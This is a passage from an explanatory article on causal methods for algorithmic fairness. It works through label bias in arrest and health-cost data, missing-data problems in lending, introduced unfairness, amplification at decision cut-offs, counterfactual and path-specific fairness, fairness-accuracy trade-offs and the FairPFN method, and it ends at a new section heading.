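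Direct and indirect effects also correspond only loosely to the legal categories of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment usually depends on intent, so an employer who adopts a postcode rule to exclude a racial group could be liable even if the causal model has no direct arrow from race to hiring. In disparate-impact cases, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities* requires plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and a large indirect effect does not identify such a policy.

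In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Disparate impact is still part of employment law, because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But an employer is now less likely to face federal action over the indirect and spurious parts of a pay gap, though the gap still has the same three parts.

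### Are the parts separate causes?

In the pay example, each part comes from its own terms in the equations. This stops being true when causes interact. Suppose a year of training still adds 50 cents to the pay of group 0 but adds a dollar for group 1:

Y := A + 0.5W + 0.5AW + Z + noise

The gap is now $3.50, of which $3 is direct or indirect. If we change group membership in the pay equation first and training second, the direct effect is $1 and the indirect effect is $2. If we change training first, the indirect effect is $1 and the direct effect is $2. One dollar arises only from the combination of the two changes, and the data give no basis for assigning it to either effect. Plečko and Bareinboim propose averaging the two orders, which gives $1.50 each. This is a reasonable convention, but it does not predict the effect of a remedy. Raising group 0's training to group 1's level would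 narrow the gap by only $1, as would paying group 0 by group 1's rule, while doing both would narrow it by $3.

Berarducci and colleagues divide the indirect effect between mediators by changing them one after another, and the order can matter here too. They prove that it makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other given A and Z. Hours and occupation are unlikely to meet the second condition, since some occupations require longer hours.

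Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In another invented firm from Plečko and Bareinboim, young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, while older women are 20 points more likely to be hired than older men. Half the population is young, so the average direct effect is zero. Among women, the average is a 3.6-point disadvantage, because the women in this example tend to be younger.

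Grouping mediators broadly causes another problem, because the basic procedure accepts or rejects the whole group W. In the analysis of government pay, W contains education and job details, but also marital and family status. An employer who can justify paying more for education would therefore also be excused for any pay difference that runs through marriage. Plečko and Bareinboim extend the method to make finer distinctions, but the extension requires a more detailed graph.

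Finally, whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators are in the dataset. If the first employer had kept no records of training, an analyst would have put the direct effect at $2 instead of $1, even though the employer had behaved the same way. The 16 points in the Adult data therefore do not show that employers pay women less for the same work.

Direct effects are easier to check in a classifier, because an auditor with access to the model's inner workings can change A, keep the other inputs fixed and see whether the prediction changes. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that without this access, nobody can confirm the absence of a direct effect, because we see each person's decision under only one value of A.

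## How do labels, sampling and training add unfairness of their own?

The examples so far assume that the dataset records the true outcome for everyone in the relevant population. Real datasets often record a substitute for the outcome or leave people out, and training can create a gap between groups even when the data contain none. A causal graph can represent each of these problems with one or two extra nodes.

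### Labels that stand in for something else

A label is the recorded outcome that a classifier learns to predict. Kusner and colleagues describe a city government that wants to estimate crime rates by neighbourhood to allocate police. Its analyst merges a register of residents with police records of arrests. Because of historically segregated housing, race influences where people live, and areas with more police produce more arrests. Crime and arrests therefore need separate nodes in the graph. An arrow runs from crime to arrests, but a path also leads from race to arrests through neighbourhood and policing.

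Equalized odds does not remove this kind of bias if the auditor measures errors against the biased label. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom have committed a crime. The police arrest 40% of the offenders in group 0 and 80% of those in group 1, and they arrest no innocent people. One classifier predicts arrests perfectly and another predicts crime perfectly.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
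|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 80 | 160 |
| **Arrest predictor** flags, among people arrested | 100% | 100% |
| Among people not arrested | 0% | 0% |
| Among offenders | 40% | 80% |
| **Crime predictor** flags, among people arrested | 100% | 100% |
| Among people not arrested | 13% | 5% |
| Among offenders | 100% | 100% |

An auditor who used arrests as the true outcome would pass the arrest predictor, which flags offenders in group 1 twice as often as offenders in group 0, and fail the crime predictor, which treats offenders alike and flags nobody innocent. Equalized odds lets the prediction depend on A through the label, so it allows any bias in the label. Kusner and colleagues propose modelling the differences in enforcement and basing predictions on that model instead of on neighbourhood directly. This requires knowledge of policing that arrest records alone do not provide.

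A smaller bias than the one in this example can also matter. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examined how conclusions about risk assessment tools depend on assumptions about the link between arrests and offences. They found that even small label biases could call the original conclusions into question on two criminal justice datasets.

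*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, though it notes that arrests for violent crime may be much less biased than arrests for drug crime. It contrasts label bias with errors in the inputs. If a black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, the black defendant has probably had more drug arrests, so a model that uses past arrests will rate him as riskier. A model that also uses race can correct for this by learning that the same number of arrests indicates less risk for a black defendant, but only if its labels are accurate.

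The effect of label bias on predictions also depends on the inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measured how well a dataset's features could predict the protected attribute, and varied this by removing the most predictive features one at a time. Label bias did the most harm in datasets whose features were strong proxies for the protected attribute. In COMPAS and another dataset with weak proxies, even the maximum level of label bias made no significant difference to equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns people with a positive outcome.

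### Health costs as a label for illness

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme.

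The algorithm did not use race, but its label was the cost of a patient's care in the following year, not their illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. In the graph, race therefore influences cost along paths that do not pass through illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

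The risk scores were roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference that an audit of costs alone would have missed.

To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new label would probably produce a smaller increase, because the simulation used each patient's actual later health, which an algorithm would have to predict.

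Their experiments with different labels are a better guide. They trained several predictors in the same way on the hospital's data. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The illness label was less useful for finding expensive patients, since the group selected on illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs and the group selected on cost for 16.5%. The illness label may also still understate the needs of Black patients, because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis.

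Labels from human judgement have a similar problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each annotator's label as a measurement that reflects both the property of interest and the social and cognitive factors that shape the annotator's perception.

### People missing from the data

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) represents this by adding the past decision, D, to the graph. Arrows run into D from the features the decision depended on, and a person's record is in the dataset only if D = 1.

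The lending example from the first section shows how this can mislead an auditor. The bank has approved everyone with an income of at least 3, so its loan records cover 100 people from group 0 and 300 from group 1. It wants to lower the threshold to 2 and tests the new rule on those records.

| Approved under the new rule | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 100 of 100 (100%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
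| All applicants | 200 of 400 (50%) | 400 of 400 (100%) |
| All applicants who would repay | 110 of 180 (61%) | 260 of 260 (100%) |

On the bank's records, the new rule satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Among actual applicants, it satisfies neither.

The records give P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A, D = 1), but equalized odds concerns P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A). The two are equal if the prediction is independent of the past decision given Y and A. That condition fails here because both the prediction and the decision depend on income. As Goel and colleagues point out, collecting more records of the same kind does not help.

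If an automated rule made the past decisions and the dataset contains every feature it used, the bank can still estimate how repayment depends on income and group, P(Y | X, A), because borrowers with an income of 4 repay as often as all applicants with an income of 4 would. This also requires some approvals at every income level. The bank in this example has never lent to anyone with an income below 3, so it would have to extrapolate to applicants with an income of 2. It cannot recover the distribution of income among applicants, P(X), from its records.

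Human decisions are harder to correct for because they may depend on something that nobody recorded. A judge, for example, can see whether a defendant's family has come to court. In lending, suppose that half of the applicants with a certain financial record have a relative who would help them in an emergency. These applicants repay 80% of the time and the others 40%. If a loan officer learns who has such a relative and lends only to them, the repayment rate in the bank's data for people with this record is 80%, although the rate for all of them would be 60%. Goel and colleagues prove that P(Y | X, A) is not recoverable when an unrecorded factor directly influences both the decision and the outcome.

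To see how much missing data matters in practice, they deleted training records that a simple classifier rated least likely to have a favourable outcome, and left the test data complete. They then trained several fairness algorithms, including one that tries to equalize false positive rates across groups. With that algorithm, the gap in false positive rates on the Adult census data was under 1 percentage point in the training data but about 7 points in the test data. On the COMPAS data, the gap was about 0.2 points in the training data and 6 in the test data.

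Some of that difference could be ordinary overfitting. The evidence is clearer for an algorithm that reweights the training data, because Goel and colleagues trained it both with and without the deletions. In the Adult test data, the gap in favourable predictions was 24 points with the deletions and 7 without. They write that all the algorithms showed significant disparities, but one was slightly fairer on the test data than on the training data.

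Kallus and Zhou studied a classifier trained on records of police stops in New York. It was meant to provide equal opportunity, but in the city's general population it would have targeted 14–15% of innocent black people and up to 20% of innocent white Hispanic people, compared with 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people.

A bank cannot observe repayment on loans it never made, but it can keep the applications it rejects. With those records, it could check whether any new rule satisfies demographic parity. Checking equalized odds also requires repayment outcomes, which the bank might estimate using random variation in its past decisions.

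### Fair labels, unfair predictions

Complete data with fair labels can still produce unfair predictions. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, define introduced total variation (ITV) as the size of the gap in average predictions minus the size of the gap in average labels:

ITV = |E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| − |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|

A positive value means that the predictions differ more between the groups than the labels do.

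An example from Kusner and colleagues shows how this can happen. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let driving style U have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. The equations are

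X := A + U (preference for red cars)

Y := U (accident risk)

The labels have no group gap, because the average risk is 0 in both groups. If the insurer predicts Y from X alone by least squares, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 1 and the variance is 1.25 (0.25 from A and 1 from U), so the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Average X is one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0, so group 1's average predicted risk is 0.8 higher, and ITV is 0.8.

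If the insurer adds A as an input, least squares gives Ŷ = X − A, which equals U, so the predictions become perfect and the gap disappears. Without A, the insurer cannot tell whether someone likes red cars because of their driving style or their group, so it gives everyone in group 1 a higher prediction than people in group 0 with the same driving style. Leaving out the protected attribute creates a disparity that did not exist in the data.

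Ashurst and colleagues give general conditions for this. They add a node to the graph for the loss, a measure of prediction error that depends on Y and Ŷ, and ask when a graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has a positive ITV. For loss functions in general, the answer is whenever at least one input meets two conditions:

- The graph allows it to be statistically associated with A (it is "d-connected" to A).
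- It can still help to predict Y when the other inputs are available.

For some loss functions, such as mean squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the inputs. With these loss functions, a positive ITV also requires that A is not an input and that knowing A could improve the prediction. The red-car graph meets all these conditions. Adding A as an input always removes the incentive for a positive ITV under such a loss function, even if the equations are not linear.

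The conditions can rule out introduced unfairness but not confirm it. To see how often it occurs, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met each set of conditions. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models under a loss that counts only right and wrong answers, and in 16% under the better-behaved kind of loss. The problem therefore does not depend on carefully chosen numbers, but these percentages do not indicate how common it is in practice, because real datasets are not random graphs. The theory also describes optimal predictors, and a poorly trained one may behave differently.

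### Should the protected attribute be an input?

An organisation may have legal reasons not to use A, and adding it can lower the predictions for some members of the group that it helps overall. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a system predicts who will pass a final music test from the results of an earlier one. Men and women are equally talented and equally likely to pass the final test, but the earlier test wrongly fails 10% of talented women and no talented men. If the system also uses each person's sex, the predicted chance of passing rises from about 10% to 14% for women who failed the earlier test, but falls slightly, from 90.5% to 90.3%, for women who passed it.

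ITV can also miss unfairness along a particular path. Suppose reviewers score job applicants, and a model learns to predict the scores from the applicants' degrees. Maths and statistics degrees are equally valuable and earn 5 points each, but the reviewers unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. The model doesn't see gender, so it predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians.

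With equal numbers of men and women, the average gap between them falls from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the predictions, so ITV is negative. But the model penalizes statistics because more women study it, whereas the reviewers treated the two degrees as equal. An auditor who regarded the path through degree as fair would overlook this penalty. Ashurst and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the effect along each path in the predictions with that in the labels.

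### Small differences and sharp cut-offs

The choice of loss function can matter as much as the choice of inputs. In one of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have maths degrees, and the rest have statistics degrees. On a hiring test, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model trained with squared error predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, which preserves this small gap. A model trained to maximize the number of correct pass-or-fail predictions predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points.

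The second model in effect applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the first model's scores. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) analyses this step with a starker example. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and a model trained on these decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company would hire all of the men and none of the women, so a gap of 0.02 in scores would become a gap of 1 in hiring rates.

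In the graph, the score S now has its own node, with an arrow to the decision Ŷ. Plečko and Bareinboim define the margin complement, M, as the difference between the two:

M = Ŷ − S

M, the decision minus the score S, is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions is the gap in S plus the gap in M, or 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. Each part provably divides further into direct, indirect and spurious effects. Under the standard fairness model, the effects on an optimal score equal the effects on the outcome. For each type of effect, an auditor can therefore separate the disparity already present in the outcome from the disparity the cut-off adds.

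A cut-off can also move a gap from one path to another. In an extended version of the example, the chance of being hired depends on gender and on having a PhD, which 50% of women and 70% of men have. Women without a PhD have a 10% chance of being hired, being male adds 10 percentage points, and a PhD adds 50. On average, the company hires 35% of women and 55% of men. Half of this 20-point gap is direct and half runs through the PhD. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company would hire exactly the people with PhDs. The gap would still be 20 points, but all of it would be indirect.

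For these values, Plečko and Bareinboim's own formula doubles both effects and gives a gap of 40 points. That result fits a continuous qualification, but not the yes-or-no PhD in their equations.

The shift matters legally if a court accepts the PhD requirement as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim propose two versions of this defence. Under weak business necessity, an allowed path may carry only the effect already present in the outcome, which is 10 points here. Strong business necessity also allows the cut-off to enlarge that effect, here to 20 points.

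They apply the method to real data in three imagined settings:

- **Intensive care.** A hospital in Boston selects the half of its patients with the highest predicted risk for closer monitoring. The direct effect makes Black patients less likely to be selected than White patients, and the cut-off adds to this. The indirect and spurious effects work in the opposite direction, and the cut-off contributes to those as well.
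- **Reoffending.** In the COMPAS data, race has no statistically significant direct effect on reoffending, but it does have one on the risk score. A cut-off of 50% makes a pronounced contribution along all three types of path.
- **Government pay.** A department gives starting bonuses to employees whom a model predicts to earn more than $50,000. The direct effect favours men, and the cut-off increases it. Along the indirect path, the cut-off makes no significant difference.

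Amplification therefore occurs in realistic data, though its size and direction vary between causal paths. Attributing it to particular paths also depends on the standard fairness model being correct.

Moving the cut-off does not always help. In the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, a cut-off above both scores would exclude everyone, and one below both would admit everyone. Ashurst and colleagues note that admitting applicants at random, each with a probability equal to their score, would preserve the original gap. Identical applicants could then get different results, which many people would consider unfair. No cut-off is needed when the decision can be a matter of degree, such as the size of an insurance payment.

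### Finding the right remedy

Suppose a lender approves one group 20 percentage points more often than another. If the lender's label understates how reliably the second group repays, it needs a better label. If it has tested its classifier only on past borrowers, it needs data on the people it refused. If the classifier relies on a trait such as a preference for red cars, it needs different inputs, possibly including the protected attribute A. If the groups' scores are almost equal, the lender should reconsider the cut-off.

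The lender can detect the last two problems by comparing the gaps in its labels, scores and decisions, but not the first two, because its dataset contains neither the true outcomes nor the missing people.

A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. Adding the protected attribute A as a feature works in the red-car example because the labels are fair. But if the label is arrests, an optimal model that includes race and minimizes squared error would reproduce each group's average arrest rate, including the whole effect of unequal policing.

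## How can a causal model be used to correct a classifier, and what does that achieve?

With a causal model, a lender can design a classifier that the protected attribute A does not influence. The best-known standard for this is counterfactual fairness, the criterion of Kusner and colleagues from the first section. To state it exactly, write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive if their protected attribute were a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person in group a with features x, and for every other group a′,

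P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a) for every y.

Both sides describe the same person, with the same background terms. The easiest way to meet the standard is to predict only from variables that are not descendants of A. The proof takes two lines:

- Changing A changes only its descendants, so any other variable N keeps its value: N(a) = N(a′).
- A prediction g(N) therefore stays the same too: g(N(a)) = g(N(a′)).

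In the lending example from the first section, income X is a descendant of A because X := 2A + U₂. The background term U₂ is not a descendant of A, and the bank can calculate it as X − 2A. Suppose the bank now approves everyone whose U₂ is at least 2, instead of everyone whose income is at least 3.

| | Income of at least 3 | U₂ of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 0 | 100 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
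| Approved in group 1 | 300 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Loans repaid in group 0 | 60 of 100 | 110 of 200 |
| Loans repaid in group 1 | 210 of 300 | 150 of 200 |
| All loans repaid | 270 of 400 | 260 of 400 |

The new rule is counterfactually fair but leaves the bank with ten fewer repaid loans. It sets an income threshold of 2 for group 0 and 4 for group 1. Two applicants with an income of 3 have the same 60% chance of repaying, but only the one in group 0 gets a loan. Kusner and colleagues would defend this on the ground that the applicant in group 0 has been held back and would have had an income of 5 as a member of group 1. A critic could answer that the bank is lending to people with the incomes they actually have. To apply the rule, the bank also needs to know each applicant's group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently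 because of race or sex, so a bank probably could not use such a rule when the groups are defined by either.

### Inferring the background terms

Most datasets do not allow such an exact calculation. The general algorithm has four steps:

1. For each person in the training data, use the causal model to infer the likely values of their background terms from A and X.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, each containing one value drawn from that range.
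3. Train a predictor of Y on the background terms and any observed non-descendants of A, leaving out everything else.
4. For a new person, infer the background terms in the same way and average the predictions.

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions. Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute A. This requires little causal knowledge, but many datasets contain few such variables or none. Level 2 adds hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that experts believe influence the observed ones. Level 3 specifies every equation fully and predicts from the error terms. For example, it may treat a grade as a group average plus an individual error term. Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more of the information in the data.

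"Counterfactual Fairness" tests the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting each student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier grades (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). The paper assumes that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT, which rules out Level 1. For Level 2, it assumes that knowledge, a hidden variable independent of race and sex, influences GPA, LSAT and first-year grades. For Level 3, it predicts GPA and LSAT from race and sex, and keeps the differences between the actual and predicted values. It trains every predictor on 80% of the students and tests it on the rest.

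| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, GPA, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | GPA and LSAT relative to what race and sex predict | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors, Fair K and Fair Add, had errors 5–6% larger than the full predictor's. That increase seems modest, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they were fair. To test for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true, generated students with their actual and with altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. They ran this test only on the two unfair predictors. The full predictor's output changed with race but hardly with sex, which had little effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model. The unaware predictor showed a similar but weaker pattern. Fair K and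 Fair Add are fair by construction if their causal models are right, but the experiment didn't test whether those models are right. The errors were also measured against actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues thought race and sex might have biased.

### Correcting only some paths

Counterfactual fairness removes every influence of A, including any that an organisation considers legitimate. Path-specific versions remove only the influence along chosen paths. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser, in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, predict from the distribution closest to the real one in which A has little or no effect along the unfair paths. Silvia Chiappa's 2019 method instead corrects a person's features at the time of prediction. It replaces the features that A has influenced along unfair paths with the values they would have had without that influence.

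The pay example from the third section shows how these choices differ. Without age, training is W := 2A + noise and hourly pay is Y := A + 0.5W + noise. Each group makes up half the staff, and training has a standard deviation of 2 years within each group. The employer trains a model on its pay records to set pay for new staff. Each predictor below also includes a constant.

| Predictor | Gap between groups | Extra mean squared error |
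|---|---|---|
| A + 0.5W | $2.00 | 0 |
| 0.6W | $1.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5W | $1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5(W − 2A) | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same pay for everyone | 0 | 2.00 |

If the employer accepts the path through training but not the direct one, it might delete A and retrain the model. The model then gives training a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, because training partly reveals a person's group, and the effect along the permitted path rises from $1.00 to $1.20. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) prevents this increase by applying weak business necessity to the permitted path, which keeps its effect at $1.00. The corrected predictor here would be 0.5W.

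The predictor 0.5(W − 2A) compares people's training with their own group's average. It is counterfactually fair, because a change of group would leave it unaltered. But Plečko and Bareinboim would reject it, since they require the direct and indirect effects to be zero separately, and here a direct effect of −$1 cancels an indirect effect of $1. The only linear predictor that satisfies them ignores training altogether, which doubles the extra error. The price of fairness therefore depends partly on which causal definition one adopts. (They work through a similar linear example, though their formula for the fully fair predictor's error halves one term by mistake.)

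Kilbertus and colleagues remove the influence of a proxy instead of the influence of A itself. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to a different value would not change the distribution of R:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

In their linear example, A influences both the proxy and a feature X, and the proxy also influences X:

X := αA + βP + noise

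R := λ_P·P + λ_X·X

If we set P to p and substitute the first equation into the second, we get R = (λ_P + λ_X·β)p + λ_X(αA + noise). The proxy drops out when λ_P = −λ_X·β. Suppose that living in a certain district (P = 1) lowers a person's credit score by 30 points, so that β = −30. A lender that ignores addresses keeps the 30-point penalty, because the score already contains it. To remove the penalty, the lender has to use the address to add 30 points for residents of the district. Leaving the proxy out of the classifier is enough only when the proxy does not influence any other input.

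This correction leaves the term λ_X·αA in place, so group membership can still affect the prediction through routes that bypass the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this. One practical advantage of their approach is that an intervention on a proxy is easier to picture than one on race or sex. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a job application.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

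The counterfactually fair lending rule approves half of each group, so it also satisfies demographic parity, which requires no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this is no accident. They prove two theorems:

- If the background terms are independent of A, the predictions of a counterfactually fair predictor have the same distribution in every group.
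- Anyone can turn a predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. They declare its output to be the person's background term and then return that term as the prediction.

They also compared three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simple alternatives on law-school data and two other datasets. Two of the alternatives did better on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of these converts each person's label into its distance from their group's average, in standard deviations, and puts everyone on a common scale.

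Silva, who helped create counterfactual fairness, replied in 2024 that neither criterion implies the other in general. A counterfactually fair predictor may use variables that are correlated with A but not caused by it. In the full pay example, a predictor based on age alone is counterfactually fair, but it gives group 1 an average of 50 cents more because that group's members are older.

In his counterexample in the other direction, a lender scores applicants by how many standard deviations their income lies from their own group's average. If incomes are normally distributed, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Take an applicant in group 0 with a score of 1. Her score as a member of group 1 depends on ρ, the correlation between the incomes people would have in one group and in the other. She would score 1 again if ρ is 1, but if ρ is 0.5 she would score 0.5 on average,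 with a wide spread, and the lender's rule is not counterfactually fair. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody's income can be observed in both groups.

Silva says that Rosenblatt and Witter mistake a mathematical construct for a real cause in their second theorem. He also objects to their experiments, in which the supposed Level 1 algorithm used every feature except the protected attributes. This is fairness through unawareness, which counterfactual fairness was meant to replace. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their theorem assumes a free choice of causal model and fails once someone else has specified the model. Silva is therefore right about the definitions. The construction is still a useful warning, because a company that can invent its own causal model can present any predictor with demographic parity as counterfactually fair.

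In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) found a more precise connection between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. In their model, the protected attribute A and a hidden variable V, such as a student's ability, both influence the features, and the features influence the outcome. They assume that V is independent of A and that A and the features together determine V exactly. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same V.

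A simulation shows why parity in the whole population is not enough. In the simulated data, V raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A predictor achieves overall parity by matching people with high values of the feature in one group to people with high values in the other. Counterfactual fairness requires matching people with high values in one group to people with low values in the other, because they have the same V.

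The equivalence relies on a looser idea of a counterfactual than the one in the first section. Generali Lince and colleagues hold V fixed but resample the rest of a person's background terms, whereas the usual three-step procedure keeps them all.

Their method ranks each person among members of their own group with the same V, then gives them the average of the groups' predictions at that rank. It adjusts an existing predictor's output without retraining. On the law-school data, comparing Black and White students, it increased the error by 5.4% over an unconstrained predictor and left 0.9% of the original unfairness. Fair K increased the error by 8.6% and left 0.15%, while a method that enforces overall parity increased it by 5.2% and left 8.8%. Because V cannot be observed, these figures use an estimate of it from Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, and how fair a predictor appears depends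 heavily on that estimate. When they estimated V with a neural network instead, their own method left 20% of the unfairness, and the overall-parity method had 16.6 times as much unfairness as the unconstrained predictor.

### What does the correction cost?

Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* (2022). They proved that decision policies that satisfy common causal definitions of fairness are almost always Pareto dominated, which means that there is another policy that every stakeholder in a large class would prefer. In their example of college admissions, the class includes everyone who is favourable or neutral towards both academic preparation and diversity. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Plečko and Bareinboim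 summarise the result as showing that, for a policy under a causal constraint, there is almost always another with higher utility and the same gap between groups.

For example, a college might plan to admit 100 of the 200 applicants from one group. Half of the 200 have an 80% chance of graduating and the other half have a 50% chance. If a causal constraint prevents the college from using the information that distinguishes the two halves, it will admit about 50 applicants from each, and about 65 of the 100 admitted will graduate. If it admitted the 100 stronger applicants instead, about 80 would graduate, and the group would still get 100 places.

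The theorem assumes that all stakeholders would rank the applicants within each group in the same order, although they may disagree about how much to value diversity. "Almost always" is also meant in a technical sense that allows exceptions. The lending rule based on U₂ seems to be one, since it is counterfactually fair yet still approves the applicants within each group who are most likely to repay. This works because the equation X := 2A + U₂ determines exactly what each person's income would have been in the other group. The Level 3 predictors rely on the assumption that counterfactuals are this exact, which is probably never true of real ones.

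Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions offers a partial reply. He intends counterfactual fairness as a constraint on predictions. A college could use a counterfactually fair prediction of graduation as one consideration among several, and separately set a minimum intake from disadvantaged backgrounds. This gives the college more freedom, but a fair prediction then no longer guarantees a fair decision.

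Plečko and Bareinboim measure how much a predictor's error increases when it has to remove the effect along a given path. They call this increase the path's excess loss. It can depend on which other effects have already been removed, so they average it over all six orders of removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They then divide the reduction in the group gap by the excess loss to see which path reduces the gap most per unit of added error.

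They applied this to the 2018 census data on government employees, using neural networks trained with a penalty for violating the causal constraints. Removing the indirect effect of sex on predicted salary reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect reduced the gap most per unit of added error. From this and two other datasets, they conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. This is expected, because the best unconstrained predictor is always at least as accurate as a constrained one on the same kind of data. The breakdown by path is more useful to an employer, who can see which effect to remove to close much of the gap with little loss of accuracy.

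Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, reach the opposite conclusion by measuring accuracy in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world where A has no effect on the outcome. Both groups have the same base rate in that world, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity no longer conflict. A fair predictor can also be more accurate there than a predictor that reproduces real-world disparities. They adjusted simulated data and American mortgage records to approximate such a world, and report that the trade-offs among fairness criteria and between fairness and accuracy disappeared in both.

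The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they compare predictions with different outcomes. If the recorded outcome is distorted, as when health costs stand in for illness, accuracy on the original data is a poor guide and the second approach makes sense. But if the recorded outcome is the real one, the correction can cause a real loss. The bank in the lending example receives ten fewer repayments under the fair rule, even if those borrowers would have repaid in a fairer world. The adjusted outcomes for the mortgage records also come from the researchers' own causal assumptions, so the result cannot confirm those assumptions.

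### Correction without a causal graph

All these methods require someone to specify a causal model. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, tried to avoid this by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to make the correction from data alone. They generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models. From each they produced a biased dataset, in which A influenced other variables, and the fair outcomes that would have resulted without any arrows out of A. They trained the transformer to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. A user only has to supply a dataset and indicate which column is the protected attribute.

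In 40% of cases across 600 artificial datasets, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN, even though some competitors had access to the true causal model. On the law-school data and the Adult census data, A had an average effect of less than 0.01 on FairPFN's predicted probabilities, and FairPFN's accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained predictor. For individuals, changing A altered the prediction by less than 0.05 in the law-school data and less than 0.2 in the census data.

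These results are impressive for a method that receives no causal graph, but Robertson and colleagues had to assume graphs for the two real datasets to measure the effects in them. Different causal models can also generate identical data, and FairPFN then favours the simple explanations that were common in its artificial training data. It therefore replaces the user's causal assumptions with those of the people who designed that data.

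FairPFN handles only one protected attribute, A, with two values, and it assumes that A shares no hidden causes with other variables. When that assumption fails, it behaves like an ordinary classifier and doesn't remove A's influence. In the law-school data, removing the influence of race made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex.

### Causally fair text

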